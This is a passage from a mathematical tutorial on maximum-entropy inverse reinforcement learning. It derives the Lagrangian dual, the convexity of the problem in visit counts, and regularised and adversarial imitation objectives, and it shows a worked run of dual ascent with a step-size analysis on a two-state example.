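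Although the min-max objective is convex, it gives a poor answer on this log. Raising $\theta_y$ without limit drives the min-max loss towards zero, and the resulting policy almost always starts with $a$, the sure route to $y$, even though the expert started with $b$. The loss depends only on where the expert ended up, so a lucky transition counts as a preference. The likelihood instead approaches its best value when $\theta_y$ is large and $\theta_x$ is much larger still, which makes $b$ attractive as the only way to reach $x$. A single trajectory is an extreme case, and the disagreement fades as the log grows. But an analyst with few recordings from a noisy environment has to choose between an objective that is easy to optimise and one that uses the expert's choices more directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally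 tractable in this setting.

Their counterexample concerns a finite log, so it does not contradict the concavity result of Zeng and colleagues, which assumes unlimited data. Zeng and colleagues prove that with a linear reward, the maximum-likelihood problem is the Lagrangian dual of the maximum-entropy problem. They conclude that the likelihood is concave, so any stationary point is a global optimum. The reward in the counterexample is also linear in $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$, but Zeng and colleagues define the likelihood as an expectation over the expert's true distribution of trajectories. Their proof replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the state that follows in the trajectory, which is valid on average but not for each recorded trajectory.

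The distinction also affects the algorithm. Zeng and colleagues derive the gradient of the likelihood as the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. If an analyst computes the expert's expectations from a finite log, this formula gives the negative gradient of the min-max objective rather than the gradient of that log's likelihood. A program that updates its reward this way is therefore solving the convex problem whenever its reward is linear, even if it is called "maximum likelihood".

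| Formulation | Convex? | Model needed? | Inner loop needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse optimality, with a margin or a value certificate | Yes, a linear program | Transition probabilities, or sampled transitions in approximate versions | No |
| Worst case over a reward class | Yes in the visit counts; a linear program when the weights are non-negative and sum to one | Transition probabilities for the linear program; a model or simulator for iterative methods | No for the linear program; yes for iterative methods |
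| Entropy-regularised min-max | Yes in the reward, and in the weights of a linear reward | Model or simulator | Yes in the standard form |
| Maximum likelihood under the soft-optimal policy | Yes for linear rewards with unlimited data or deterministic transitions; otherwise not in general | Model or simulator | Yes in the bi-level form |

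## Deriving the dual: the reward as a multiplier on matching the expert

The entropy-regularised min-max problem searches over rewards, but it is also the Lagrangian dual of a problem that contains no reward. That problem requires the learner to visit every state-action pair as often as the expert does. In Ho and Ermon's derivation, the recovered reward is the set of Lagrange multipliers on this requirement, one for each pair.

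### From matched visits to a reward

Let $\mathcal D$ be the set of tables $\rho$ that satisfy the Bellman flow constraints, and write causal entropy as a function of visit counts:

$$\bar H(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\big(\log\rho(s)-\log\rho(s,a)\big),$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the total number of visits to state $s$, whatever the action.

The starting problem, or primal, is

$$\max_{\rho\in\mathcal D}\ \bar H(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(s,a)=\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s,a.$$

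This problem is trivial as a way of finding a policy, because only the expert's own visits satisfy the constraints. The optimal value is therefore the expert's causal entropy. The analyst solves the problem to obtain its multipliers.

Attach a multiplier $r(s,a)$ to each constraint. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\rho,r)=\bar H(\rho)+\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big).$$

Each visit to $(s,a)$ beyond the expert's total adds $r(s,a)$ to the Lagrangian, and each missing visit subtracts it, so the multiplier acts as a reward. Ho and Ermon minimise negative entropy instead of maximising entropy, so their multipliers are costs, $c=-r$.

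The dual function is the maximum of $L$ over valid visit counts with the multipliers held fixed. The expert's term does not depend on $\rho$ and comes out of the maximum:

$$g(r)=\max_{\rho\in\mathcal D}\Big\{\bar H(\rho)+\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\rho(s,a)\Big\}-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a).$$

Every $\rho$ in $\mathcal D$ belongs to some policy, and $\sum r\rho$ is that policy's expected return. Replacing visit counts with policies therefore gives

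$$g(r)=\max_\pi\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)-\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[r].$$

Minimising $g$ over $r$ is the inverse problem from the previous section, with every possible reward table allowed. The maximisation inside $g$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

Gleave and Toyer use fewer multipliers by requiring only that the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's. Each feature has one multiplier $\theta_i$, and together they give the reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The primal is then no longer trivial, because many policies may share the expert's feature expectations, and the solution is the one with the highest entropy. In the two-state process, the two versions of the problem are the same because the number of visits to B determines all the other visits.

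With one multiplier for each pair, the best reward is not unique. The two-state process has three matching constraints, but its valid visit counts form a line segment, so matching one entry matches them all. The other two constraints are redundant, so the reward can move in two directions without changing $g$. This is why a reward of $-0.693$ for each action in A and zero in B explains the expert exactly as well as $\theta=0.693$. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that in general there is one such direction for each state, provided the expert gives every action some probability.

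### State values as multipliers on the flow constraints

The inner maximum has constraints of its own, the flow equations. Attach a multiplier $V(s)$ to the equation for each state and add

$$\sum_s V(s)\Big(p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}\rho(\bar s,\bar a)P(s|\bar s,\bar a)-\sum_a\rho(s,a)\Big)$$

to the return and the entropy. The derivative of $\bar H$ with respect to $\rho(s,a)$ is $-\log\pi_\rho(a|s)$, because the remaining terms cancel. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

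$$r(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s)=0,$$

which rearranges to the softmax $\pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one, $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The soft Bellman equation is thus the optimality condition of the inner problem, and the soft values are its multipliers.

To find the value of the inner maximum, we multiply the condition by $\rho(s,a)$ and sum over all pairs. Everything cancels except $\sum_s p_0(s)V(s)$. In the two-state process, this sum is the $V(A)$ term in the dual function $V(A)-8.182\,\theta$.

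Gleave and Toyer derive the same softmax for fixed-length tasks by optimising over the policy itself. That problem is non-convex, so setting the derivatives to zero finds a stationary point that may not be the maximum. If the variables are visit counts instead, a stationary point is always the maximum.

### Why visit counts make the problem convex

The two-state process shows the difference between the two choices of variable. Suppose $\theta=-1$, so that the agent receives a reward of $-1$ for each step in B. The return plus entropy is $-5.646$ for the policy that chooses to go with probability 0.3 and $-7.793$ for the policy that does so with probability 0.7. If it were concave in this probability, its value at 0.5 would be at least the average of the two, $-6.720$, but it is $-6.922$.

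Averaging the visits instead gives a policy that goes with probability 0.435. Its return plus entropy is $-6.570$, which is above the average of the two original policies' values, as concavity requires. The objective is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which quantity is averaged.

Visit counts are not a linear function of a policy's action probabilities, which makes it hard to optimise over policies directly. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) makes the same point about a different objective, the entropy of the states an agent visits. In its six-state example, mixing two policies action by action gives less entropy than the average of their entropies. The same nonlinearity affects the matching constraint, which *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) identifies as the non-convex part of the infinite-horizon problem.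 That paper credits Zhou and colleagues (2018) with removing the non-convexity by changing variables from policies to visit counts.

After the change, the flow and matching constraints are linear and only the entropy needs a proof. Ho and Ermon use the log-sum inequality, which for positive numbers reads

$$(a_1+a_2)\log\frac{a_1+a_2}{b_1+b_2}\;\le\;a_1\log\frac{a_1}{b_1}+a_2\log\frac{a_2}{b_2},$$

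with equality only if $a_1/b_1=a_2/b_2$. Take two occupancy measures and mix them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the weighted visits to a pair $(s,a)$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the weighted visits to the state $s$. Summing over pairs and reversing the sign shows that the entropy of the mixture is at least the mixture of the entropies. Equality requires the same action probabilities in both, and two policies with the same action probabilities have the same visits. The concavity is therefore strict.

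The same is true of penalties other than entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if a penalty is strictly convex in the action probabilities in each state, then its average over the states the policy visits is strictly convex in the visit counts. This corrects a remark in earlier work that strict convexity might not carry over.

### No duality gap, but sometimes no finite reward

Strong duality means that the smallest value of $g$ equals the expert's entropy. The dual minimises over $r$ the maximum of $L$ over $\rho$. Swapping the order of the two optimisations gives the primal, because the minimum of $L$ over $r$ is minus infinity unless $\rho$ matches the expert's in every entry. By a minimax theorem, the swap leaves the optimal value unchanged, since $L$ is concave in $\rho$ and linear in $r$, and $\mathcal D$ is convex, closed and bounded.

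Under Slater's condition, a finite reward also attains the minimum. Here the condition requires the expert's visits to lie in the relative interior of $\mathcal D$, away from the faces where some entry is zero. If the expert never takes some available action, its visits lie on such a face. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that no finite reward makes this expert soft-optimal, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite there.

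For the expert who always goes, the dual function is $V(A)-9\theta$. It equals 0.490 at $\theta=1$, 0.011 at $\theta=5$ and 0.0001 at $\theta=10$. The values approach zero, which is this expert's entropy, so there is no duality gap. They never reach zero, so a program minimising this function would keep raising the reward for as long as it ran.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a similar argument for a related problem, in which agents maximise return plus entropy while keeping certain expected costs within limits. It proves strong duality by rewriting the problem in visit counts and then applying Slater's condition.

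The argument depends on a fixed discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts with different, unknown discount factors, which the analyst must infer along with the reward. Strong duality then fails. Even at a reward that reproduces the experts' visits, increasing a discount factor raises the Lagrangian above the entropy of the matching solution, because a longer horizon contains more randomness. For example, the coin-tossing expert's causal entropy is $\log 2/(1-0.5\gamma)$, which rises from 1.260 at $\gamma=0.9$ to 1.373 at $\gamma=0.99$.

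### Reading the policy off the reward

If a reward $\tilde r$ minimises $g$, then entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$ produces a policy whose visits match the expert's exactly (Ho and Ermon, Corollary 3.2.1).

By strong duality, $g(\tilde r)$ equals the expert's entropy. The Lagrangian at the expert's visits also equals the expert's entropy, since the mismatch is zero there. The expert's visits therefore attain the maximum that defines $g(\tilde r)$. By strict concavity, no other table of visit counts attains it, so reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$ must return the expert's visits.

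The last step requires strict concavity. Without it, the expert's policy may be only one of many best responses to the recovered reward, as it was at $\theta=0$ in the worst-case formulation.

### Checking the result by hand

The table gives the dual function of the two-state process at four rewards, along with the behaviour of the soft-optimal policy.

| $\theta$ | Chance of "go" | Visits to B | Visits to B minus the expert's | Dual value |
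|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.165 | 5.975 | −2.207 | 1.802 |
| 0.5 | 0.416 | 7.892 | −0.290 | 1.286 |
| $\log 2=0.693$ | 0.5 | 8.182 | 0 | 1.260 |
| 1 | 0.613 | 8.465 | 0.283 | 1.308 |

At the minimum, $V(A)=10\log 2=6.931$ and the expert's return is $8.182\times0.693=5.671$. The difference, 1.260, equals the expert's causal entropy, $1.818\log 2$. The equality is exact because visits to A and B add up to ten, so $(10-8.182)\log 2=1.818\log 2$.

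The multiplier also measures how fast the optimal value changes when the constraint shifts, as in the small problem with $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the learner had to make 8.192 visits to B instead of 8.182, its largest possible causal entropy would fall by 0.0070, or about 0.70 per additional visit. As the shift shrinks, this rate approaches $\log 2$. The recovered reward for a step in B is thus the causal entropy that the expert gives up, at the margin, to spend one more step there.

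### Limits on the cost become penalties on the mismatch

Real methods rarely allow every reward table. Ho and Ermon describe restrictions of all kinds with a regulariser $\psi$, a convex function that assigns a penalty to each cost table. (This part uses costs, as they do.) The regularised inverse problem is

$$\max_c\;\Big\{-\psi(c)+\min_\pi\big(\mathbb E_\pi[c]-H(\pi)\big)-\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c]\Big\}.$$

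Their Proposition 3.2 identifies the policy that comes from solving this problem and then running reinforcement learning on the resulting cost. It is the solution of

$$\min_\pi\;\big\{-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})\big\},$$

where $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. To derive it, write the inverse problem in visit counts and swap the two optimisations, as before:

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal D}\;\Big\{-\bar H(\rho)+\max_c\Big(\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)-\psi(c)\Big)\Big\}.$$

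The inner maximum is, by definition, $\psi^*$ evaluated at the mismatch. Again, because the entropy is strictly concave, reinforcement learning on the recovered cost returns only this solution.

The penalty on the mismatch rises less steeply when the regulariser keeps costs closer to zero, and the learner then gives up some accuracy in exchange for entropy. Suppose we add the regulariser $\tfrac12\theta^2$ in the two-state process. Its conjugate, the penalty on the mismatch, is half the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's visits to B. The optimum moves from $\theta=0.693$ to 0.430, and the learner goes with probability 0.383 and makes 7.752 visits to B. It makes 0.430 fewer visits than the expert, which matches $\theta$ because the slope of the regulariser must equal the mismatch at the optimum.

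*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this balance to bound errors in the reward. If $\psi$ is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some $\mu > 0$ everywhere, then the distance between the best reward for the current policy and the reward at the optimum is at most $1/\mu$ times the mismatch in visits. The proof assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the optimum, which is generally false with an entropy bonus, as in the example just described. The argument still works if we measure the mismatch from the optimal learner's visits instead of the expert's.

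### Working out the conjugates

If $\psi$ is constant, it places no restriction on $c$. The maximum over $c$ is then infinite whenever an entry of $\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}$ is nonzero, because the cost of that state-action pair can grow without bound. The penalty is therefore zero for a perfect match and infinite otherwise, which recovers the original matching problem.

Let $\psi$ be zero for linear costs $w\cdot\phi$ with $\|w\|_2\le1$ and infinite for all others. The best $w$ points along the difference in feature expectations, so the penalty is the Euclidean length of that difference. This is Abbeel and Ng's objective with entropy added.

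When the costs are linear with non-negative weights that sum to one, the penalty is the largest amount by which the learner exceeds the expert on any single cost feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

If the learner exceeds the expert by 0.3 on one of two cost features and falls 0.4 below on the other, the Euclidean penalty is 0.5. With non-negative weights the penalty is 0.3, because doing better than the expert adds no penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, for which the penalty is the largest gap in either direction, here 0.4. They note that other reward classes lead to other standard distances between distributions, including the Wasserstein distance.

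*The adversarial choice.* Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any negative cost and averages a penalty over the expert's visits:

$$\psi_{GA}(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big(-c(s,a)-\log\big(1-e^{c(s,a)}\big)\Big).$$

The penalty becomes very large if the cost of a pair that the expert visits is close to zero, the highest value allowed. In the conjugate, the terms $-\rho_{\pi_E}c$ and $+\rho_{\pi_E}c$ cancel. Writing $D=e^{c}$, which lies between 0 and 1, leaves

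$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\sum_{s,a}\max_{D}\;\big\{\rho_\pi\log D+\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D)\big\}.$$

This is the objective of a classifier that tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, where $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner. Setting the derivative to zero gives $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E})$. Putting this back turns the sum into

$$D_{KL}\Big(\rho_\pi\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E}}2\Big)+D_{KL}\Big(\rho_{\pi_E}\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E}}2\Big)-\frac{2\log2}{1-\gamma}.$$

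The two Kullback–Leibler terms form the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the visits are equal. The last term is a constant, so it does not affect the policy. Ho and Ermon prove more generally that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss yields a regulariser of this type, with its own divergence. The logistic loss yields $\psi_{GA}$.

Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is flat near a perfect match, the entropy bonus pulls the learner away from the expert. In the two-state process, the learner goes with probability 0.335 instead of the expert's 0.5. Ho and Ermon give the entropy an adjustable weight $\lambda$, which they set to zero on all but one of their tasks. With $\lambda=0$ the match is exact, but $D=\tfrac12$ for every state–action pair, so the final cost is the same everywhere and contains no information about the expert's preferences.

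*Squared rewards.* Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, compare two penalties on the squared reward. Garg and colleagues had earlier averaged it over the expert's visits, which leads to a chi-squared divergence, a sum of squared differences divided by the expert's visits. The best reward is then hugely negative wherever the learner often goes and the expert seldom does. Averaging over an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's visits avoids this. With a penalty of strength $k$, the best reward is

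$$r(s,a)=\frac1k\cdot\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

which always lies between $-1/k$ and $1/k$. But the regulariser now depends on the learner's policy, so Proposition 3.2 no longer applies as it stands. As Al-Hafez and colleagues point out, the usual softmax no longer solves the inner problem either, and they add a correction term to the action values to account for this.

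| Restriction or penalty on the cost | Resulting penalty on the mismatch | Can the learner match the expert exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero for a perfect match, infinite otherwise | Yes, always |
| Linear, weights of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature expectations | Only if the class contains a suitable cost |
| Linear, non-negative weights that sum to one | Largest excess on a single cost feature | Only if the class contains a suitable cost |
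| $\psi_{GA}$ | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant | Yes, if the entropy weight is zero |
| Squared reward, averaged over the expert's visits | Chi-squared divergence from the expert | Yes, if the entropy weight is zero |
| Squared reward, averaged over a mixture of both | Chi-squared divergence between the expert and the mixture | Yes, if the entropy weight is zero |

### Exact matching on finite data, and classes that are too narrow

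An unrestricted cost works well in theory, where the expert's true visits are known. In a large environment, a finite log leaves most entries of the estimated visit table at zero. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would then forbid the learner from visiting those state-action pairs, merely because the log is short. Exact matching also imposes one constraint per state-action pair, which is too many to handle in such an environment.

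Even in the two-state process, the best reward is infinite if the expert goes at the first step in every recording, because the estimated visits are then those of an expert who always goes. The chance of this is one half with one recording and about one in a thousand with ten.

Random transitions cause a further problem because the recorded counts may not satisfy the flow constraints. If an action leads to two states with equal probability and the log contains only one transition for that action, no policy can reproduce the counts. The primal then has no solution, and the dual function decreases without limit.

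Restricting the class solves these problems. For linear rewards whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

$$N=\Big\lceil\frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}\Big\rceil$$

recorded trajectories are enough. Here $d$ is the number of features, $R$ is the largest absolute value of any feature, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The learner then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert on the expert's true objective, measured per step, provided that the true reward belongs to the class. For $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula asks for 11,805 trajectories with one feature and 33,910 with a thousand. These are worst-case numbers and far larger than a process with two states should need. The useful part is that $N$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of features and does not depend on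 the number of states.

The restriction also has a drawback, because the learner can recover the expert's behaviour only if the class contains a reward that produces it. In the two-state process, limiting $\theta$ to between $-1$ and 1 keeps 0.693 in the class, so the learner matches the expert exactly. If the limit is 0.5, the best available reward is $\theta=0.5$ and the learner makes 0.290 too few visits to B. A poor choice of feature does more damage. If the only feature counts time steps, every policy matches the expert on it, so the learner just maximises entropy and goes with probability 0.165. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, both linear classes did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged robot.

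### Average rewards and large populations

The derivation also works without discounting and with many agents. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) applies it to games in which each member of a large population responds to the population's distribution over states, and rewards are averaged over the long run. The paper treats that distribution as known from the data, so the frequency of visits to each state is fixed and only the split among actions remains open.

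For linear rewards, they attach multipliers to the feature, flow and state-distribution constraints all at once. The inner maximum then has an explicit formula, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over state-action pairs, and there is no duality gap. They show that gradient descent with a constant step size solves the dual. For an infinite-dimensional class of rewards, they return to the soft Bellman equation, whose operator is not a contraction without a discount factor. They restore the contraction by subtracting a shared part from every transition distribution, so that the remaining probabilities sum to less than one, much as they would with discounting.

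## Running dual ascent: the classical loop step by step

The dual function is convex in the reward weights, so gradient descent can minimise it. Ziebart and colleagues gave the loop in 2010 for tasks of fixed length. With discounting and no fixed end, it looks like this:

```
input: transitions P, start p0, discount γ, features φ,
       expert's feature expectations μ_E, step size α
θ ← 0,  V ← 0
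repeat
    # solve the soft Bellman equation for the current reward
    repeat
        Q(s,a) ← θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')
        V(s)   ← log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)
    until V stops changing
    π(a|s) ← exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

    # roll the policy forward to get its visits
    ρ ← p0
    repeat
        ρ(s) ← p0(s) + γ Σ_{s̄,ā} ρ(s̄) π(ā|s̄) P(s|s̄,ā)
    until ρ stops changing

    # compare with the expert and adjust the reward
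    μ ← Σ_{s,a} ρ(s) π(a|s) φ(s,a)
    θ ← θ − α (μ − μ_E)
until μ − μ_E is small
return θ, π
```

The loop uses the expert's data only through $\mu_E$, which the analyst computes once from the log. It lowers a feature's weight when the learner has more of that feature than the expert, and raises it when the learner has less. In a task of fixed length, one backward sweep over the time steps gives the exact soft values and one forward sweep gives the exact visits, so neither inner "repeat" is necessary.

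The loop also handles continuous states when the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic, because a short matrix recursion then gives the soft values. Ziebart and colleagues used this to learn a hovering controller for a simulated helicopter from five noisy flights of 100 time steps each. No cost function has an optimal trajectory that matches the features of such flights, and a margin-based planner trained on them performed poorly under the true cost. The optimal controller for the cost recovered by the loop did at least as well as the demonstrations.

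### Why the gradient ignores the change in the policy

The update uses $\mu(\pi)-\mu_E$ as the gradient of the dual function. This looks incomplete, because changing $\theta$ also changes the best policy, and the formula has no term for this.

Write the dual function as

$$g(\theta)=\max_\pi\big\{\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)+H(\pi)\big\}-\theta\cdot\mu_E$$

and let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy that attains the maximum. At some other weights $\theta'$, the old policy is still available, though it may no longer be the best. Hence

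$$g(\theta')\;\ge\;\theta'\cdot\mu(\pi_\theta)+H(\pi_\theta)-\theta'\cdot\mu_E\;=\;g(\theta)+(\theta'-\theta)\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_\theta)-\mu_E\big).$$

The right-hand side is a plane that touches $g$ at $\theta$ and lies on or below it everywhere else. If $g$ is smooth at $\theta$, the plane's slope must be the gradient of $g$. Causal entropy makes $g$ smooth because it leaves only one best policy for each reward. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* derives the same formula for its own dual from Danskin's theorem, a general result about derivatives of a maximum.

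A direct calculation shows where the missing term goes. In a single state, the soft value is $V=\sum_a\pi_a(Q_a-\log\pi_a)$. Changing the probabilities by small amounts $d\pi_a$, with the action values held fixed, changes $V$ by

$$\sum_a\big(Q_a-\log\pi_a-1\big)\,d\pi_a.$$

For the softmax policy, $Q_a-\log\pi_a$ equals $V$ for every action, so the sum is $(V-1)\sum_a d\pi_a$. This is zero, because probabilities that add up to one can only change by amounts that add up to zero. Only the change in the action values is left, and Gleave and Toyer follow it from state to state:

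$$\nabla V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\nabla V(s')\Big).$$

This is the ordinary equation for evaluating a fixed policy, with the features in place of the reward. Its solution is the policy's feature expectations from $s$ onwards. For a nonlinear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)$ replaces $\phi(s,a)$ and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

In the two-state process, raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.01 raises $V(A)$ by 0.0601. The old policy's 5.975 visits to B account for 0.0597 of the increase. Switching to the new best policy adds less than 0.0004.

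### A run on the two-state process

Two identities make the run easy to reproduce. If $p$ is the soft-optimal probability of going, then staying has probability $1-p=e^{-0.1V(A)}$, so

$$V(A)=-10\log(1-p),\qquad 9\theta=\log p-10\log(1-p).$$

For each $\theta$ one solves the second equation for $p$. The learner then makes $10-1/(0.1+0.9p)$ visits to B. Starting from $\theta=0$ with a step size of 0.1, the loop produces these values:

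| Step | $\theta$ | Chance of "go" | Visits to B | Visits to B minus the expert's | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 5.975 | −2.207 | 1.802 |
| 1 | 0.221 | 0.279 | 7.148 | −1.033 | 1.459 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.331 | 7.488 | −0.694 | 1.370 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.365 | 7.668 | −0.513 | 1.329 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 0.390 | 7.783 | −0.399 | 1.305 |
| 5 | 0.485 | 0.409 | 7.863 | −0.319 | 1.291 |
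| 10 | 0.597 | 0.460 | 8.053 | −0.129 | 1.266 |
| 20 | 0.669 | 0.490 | 8.152 | −0.030 | 1.261 |
| Limit | 0.693 | 0.5 | 8.182 | 0 | 1.260 |

The first step removes more than 60% of the dual's excess over its minimum. After ten steps the dual value is within 0.006 of the limit, but $\theta$ is still 14% too low. A program that stops when the dual value seems to have settled will therefore return a poor reward. Using the gap in visits to decide when to stop is safer.

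*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* proves a general version of this for agents that must keep certain expected totals above a threshold. The amount by which the policy misses its threshold shrinks only with the square root of the remaining error in the dual. This matches the table, where the dual error falls by a factor of about 17 between steps 10 and 20 and the gap in visits falls by a factor of about 4.

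### Choosing the step size

How large a step the loop can take depends on how sharply the dual function curves. In the example, the second derivative is

$$g''(\theta)=\frac{810\,p(1-p)}{(1+9p)^3},$$

which is 7.28 at $\theta=0$ and 1.22 at the minimum. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error in $\theta$ by about $1-1.22\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ the factor is 0.88, so the error halves about every five steps. If $\alpha$ is above 1.64, the factor is below $-1$ and the loop can't settle.

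A step size of 1 works much better here than 0.1. The weights go from 0 to 2.207, 1.527, 0.993, 0.715 and 0.689, and after these five steps the gap is 0.005 visits. The first step overshoots badly, but the steps back down are smaller. No policy makes more than 9 visits to B, so the gradient on those steps can never exceed 0.818 in magnitude.

In a large problem the analyst doesn't know the curvature and might turn to a theoretical bound. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* proves one for the dual of an entropy-regularised problem with $m$ constraints, where the constrained quantities lie between 0 and 1 at each step and the entropy has weight $\tau$. The gradient changes by at most

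$$\frac{m}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}$$

per unit change in the multipliers, and the reciprocal of this number is a safe step size. The paper's constraints are inequalities, so its multipliers are non-negative, as $\theta$ is throughout the run above.

For the two-state process, with $m=1$, $\tau=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 1,000 and the safe step is 0.001. The curvature never exceeds 7.28 for non-negative $\theta$, so the bound is at least 137 times too large, and over 800 times too large at the minimum. The loop needs more than 1,100 steps of 0.001 to reduce the gap to 0.129, compared with ten steps of 0.1.

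The bound has to hold for every process with the same discount factor, including much worse ones. It is more useful as a guide to scaling. Moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound a thousand times larger, and doubling the number of features doubles it. In practice one can choose the step by trial. The inner solution already provides the dual value, $\sum_s p_0(s)V(s)-\theta\cdot\mu_E$, so a program can try a large step and halve it whenever the dual value goes up. (Each trial does cost another inner solution.)

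### Errors in the inner solution

The gradient formula assumes that $\pi$ is the exact soft-optimal policy. If the inner solver stops early, $Q_a-\log\pi_a$ varies across actions, so the dropped term is no longer zero.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* bounds the resulting error. Suppose the inner policy's return plus entropy falls short of the best possible by $\Delta$. The gradient is then wrong by at most

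$$\frac{\sqrt{2m\,\Delta}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

In the example, take $\theta=\log 2$ and suppose the solver returns a policy that goes with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5. Its shortfall is only 0.0099 out of a total of 6.931, but its visits to B are off by 0.162. The bound on this error, 4.45, is again loose, but the error does scale with the square root of the shortfall. Halving the gradient error therefore requires cutting the shortfall to a quarter, so an inner solution that looks nearly perfect by its own objective may still give a noticeably wrong gradient.

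These errors do not cancel over the run. The paper shows that the final dual error has two parts, one inversely proportional to the number of steps and the other proportional to the average gradient error, however long the loop runs. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the dual shrinks the effect of old errors by a factor of $1-\alpha\kappa/2$ at each step. If the gradient is always wrong by at most $\delta$, the weights end up within $2\delta/\kappa$ of the penalised optimum. But the penalty also moves the optimum. With $\kappa=1$, it is the regulariser from the previous section, which lowered $\theta$ from 0.693 to 0.430.

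An inexact inner solution can give the wrong reward even when the gap is zero. Suppose a program starts with all values at zero and runs a single sweep of soft value iteration. Staying and going then both have an action value of zero, so the policy goes with probability 0.5, which happens to be the expert's policy. The gap is zero, so the program stops at $\theta=0$ and reports a perfect match. The policy does match the expert's, but the reward is wrong because the policy is not soft-optimal for it. A second sweep lowers the probability of going to 0.349, and the loop starts updating $\theta$.

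A sensible check is therefore to solve the inner problem accurately once more at the end, using the final reward, and compare the resulting visits with the expert's. During the run, starting each inner solution from the previous values, as the pseudocode does, helps because the reward changes little from one step to the next.

### What happens without entropy

The older loops of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire have the same outer structure, but their inner problem is reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the dual function in the example is the gap from the worst-case formulation. Its slope is $0.818$ for positive $\theta$ and $-8.182$ for negative $\theta$, so it is not differentiable at its minimum, $\theta=0$.

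Suppose we run the loop on this function with a step of 0.1, starting from $\theta=0.05$. The learner always goes, visits B too often, and $\theta$ falls by 0.082 to $-0.032$. The learner then always stays, and $\theta$ rises by 0.818. Ten small steps down bring it back to $-0.032$ and the cycle repeats, so the policy never settles. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe this as the typical behaviour of such a loop without entropy, but note that the average of its policies is close to a solution. Here the average is an exact solution. Each cycle contains ten rounds of always going, with 9 visits to B each, and one round of always staying, with none, so the mean is 90/11, or 8.182, which is the expert's total.

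### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng build the averaging into the algorithm. Their projection method keeps a point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. In each round it does the following:

1. Set the reward weights to $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$, the direction from the mixture to the expert. Stop if the length of $w$ is below a tolerance $\epsilon$.
2. Find the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu$.
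3. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$:

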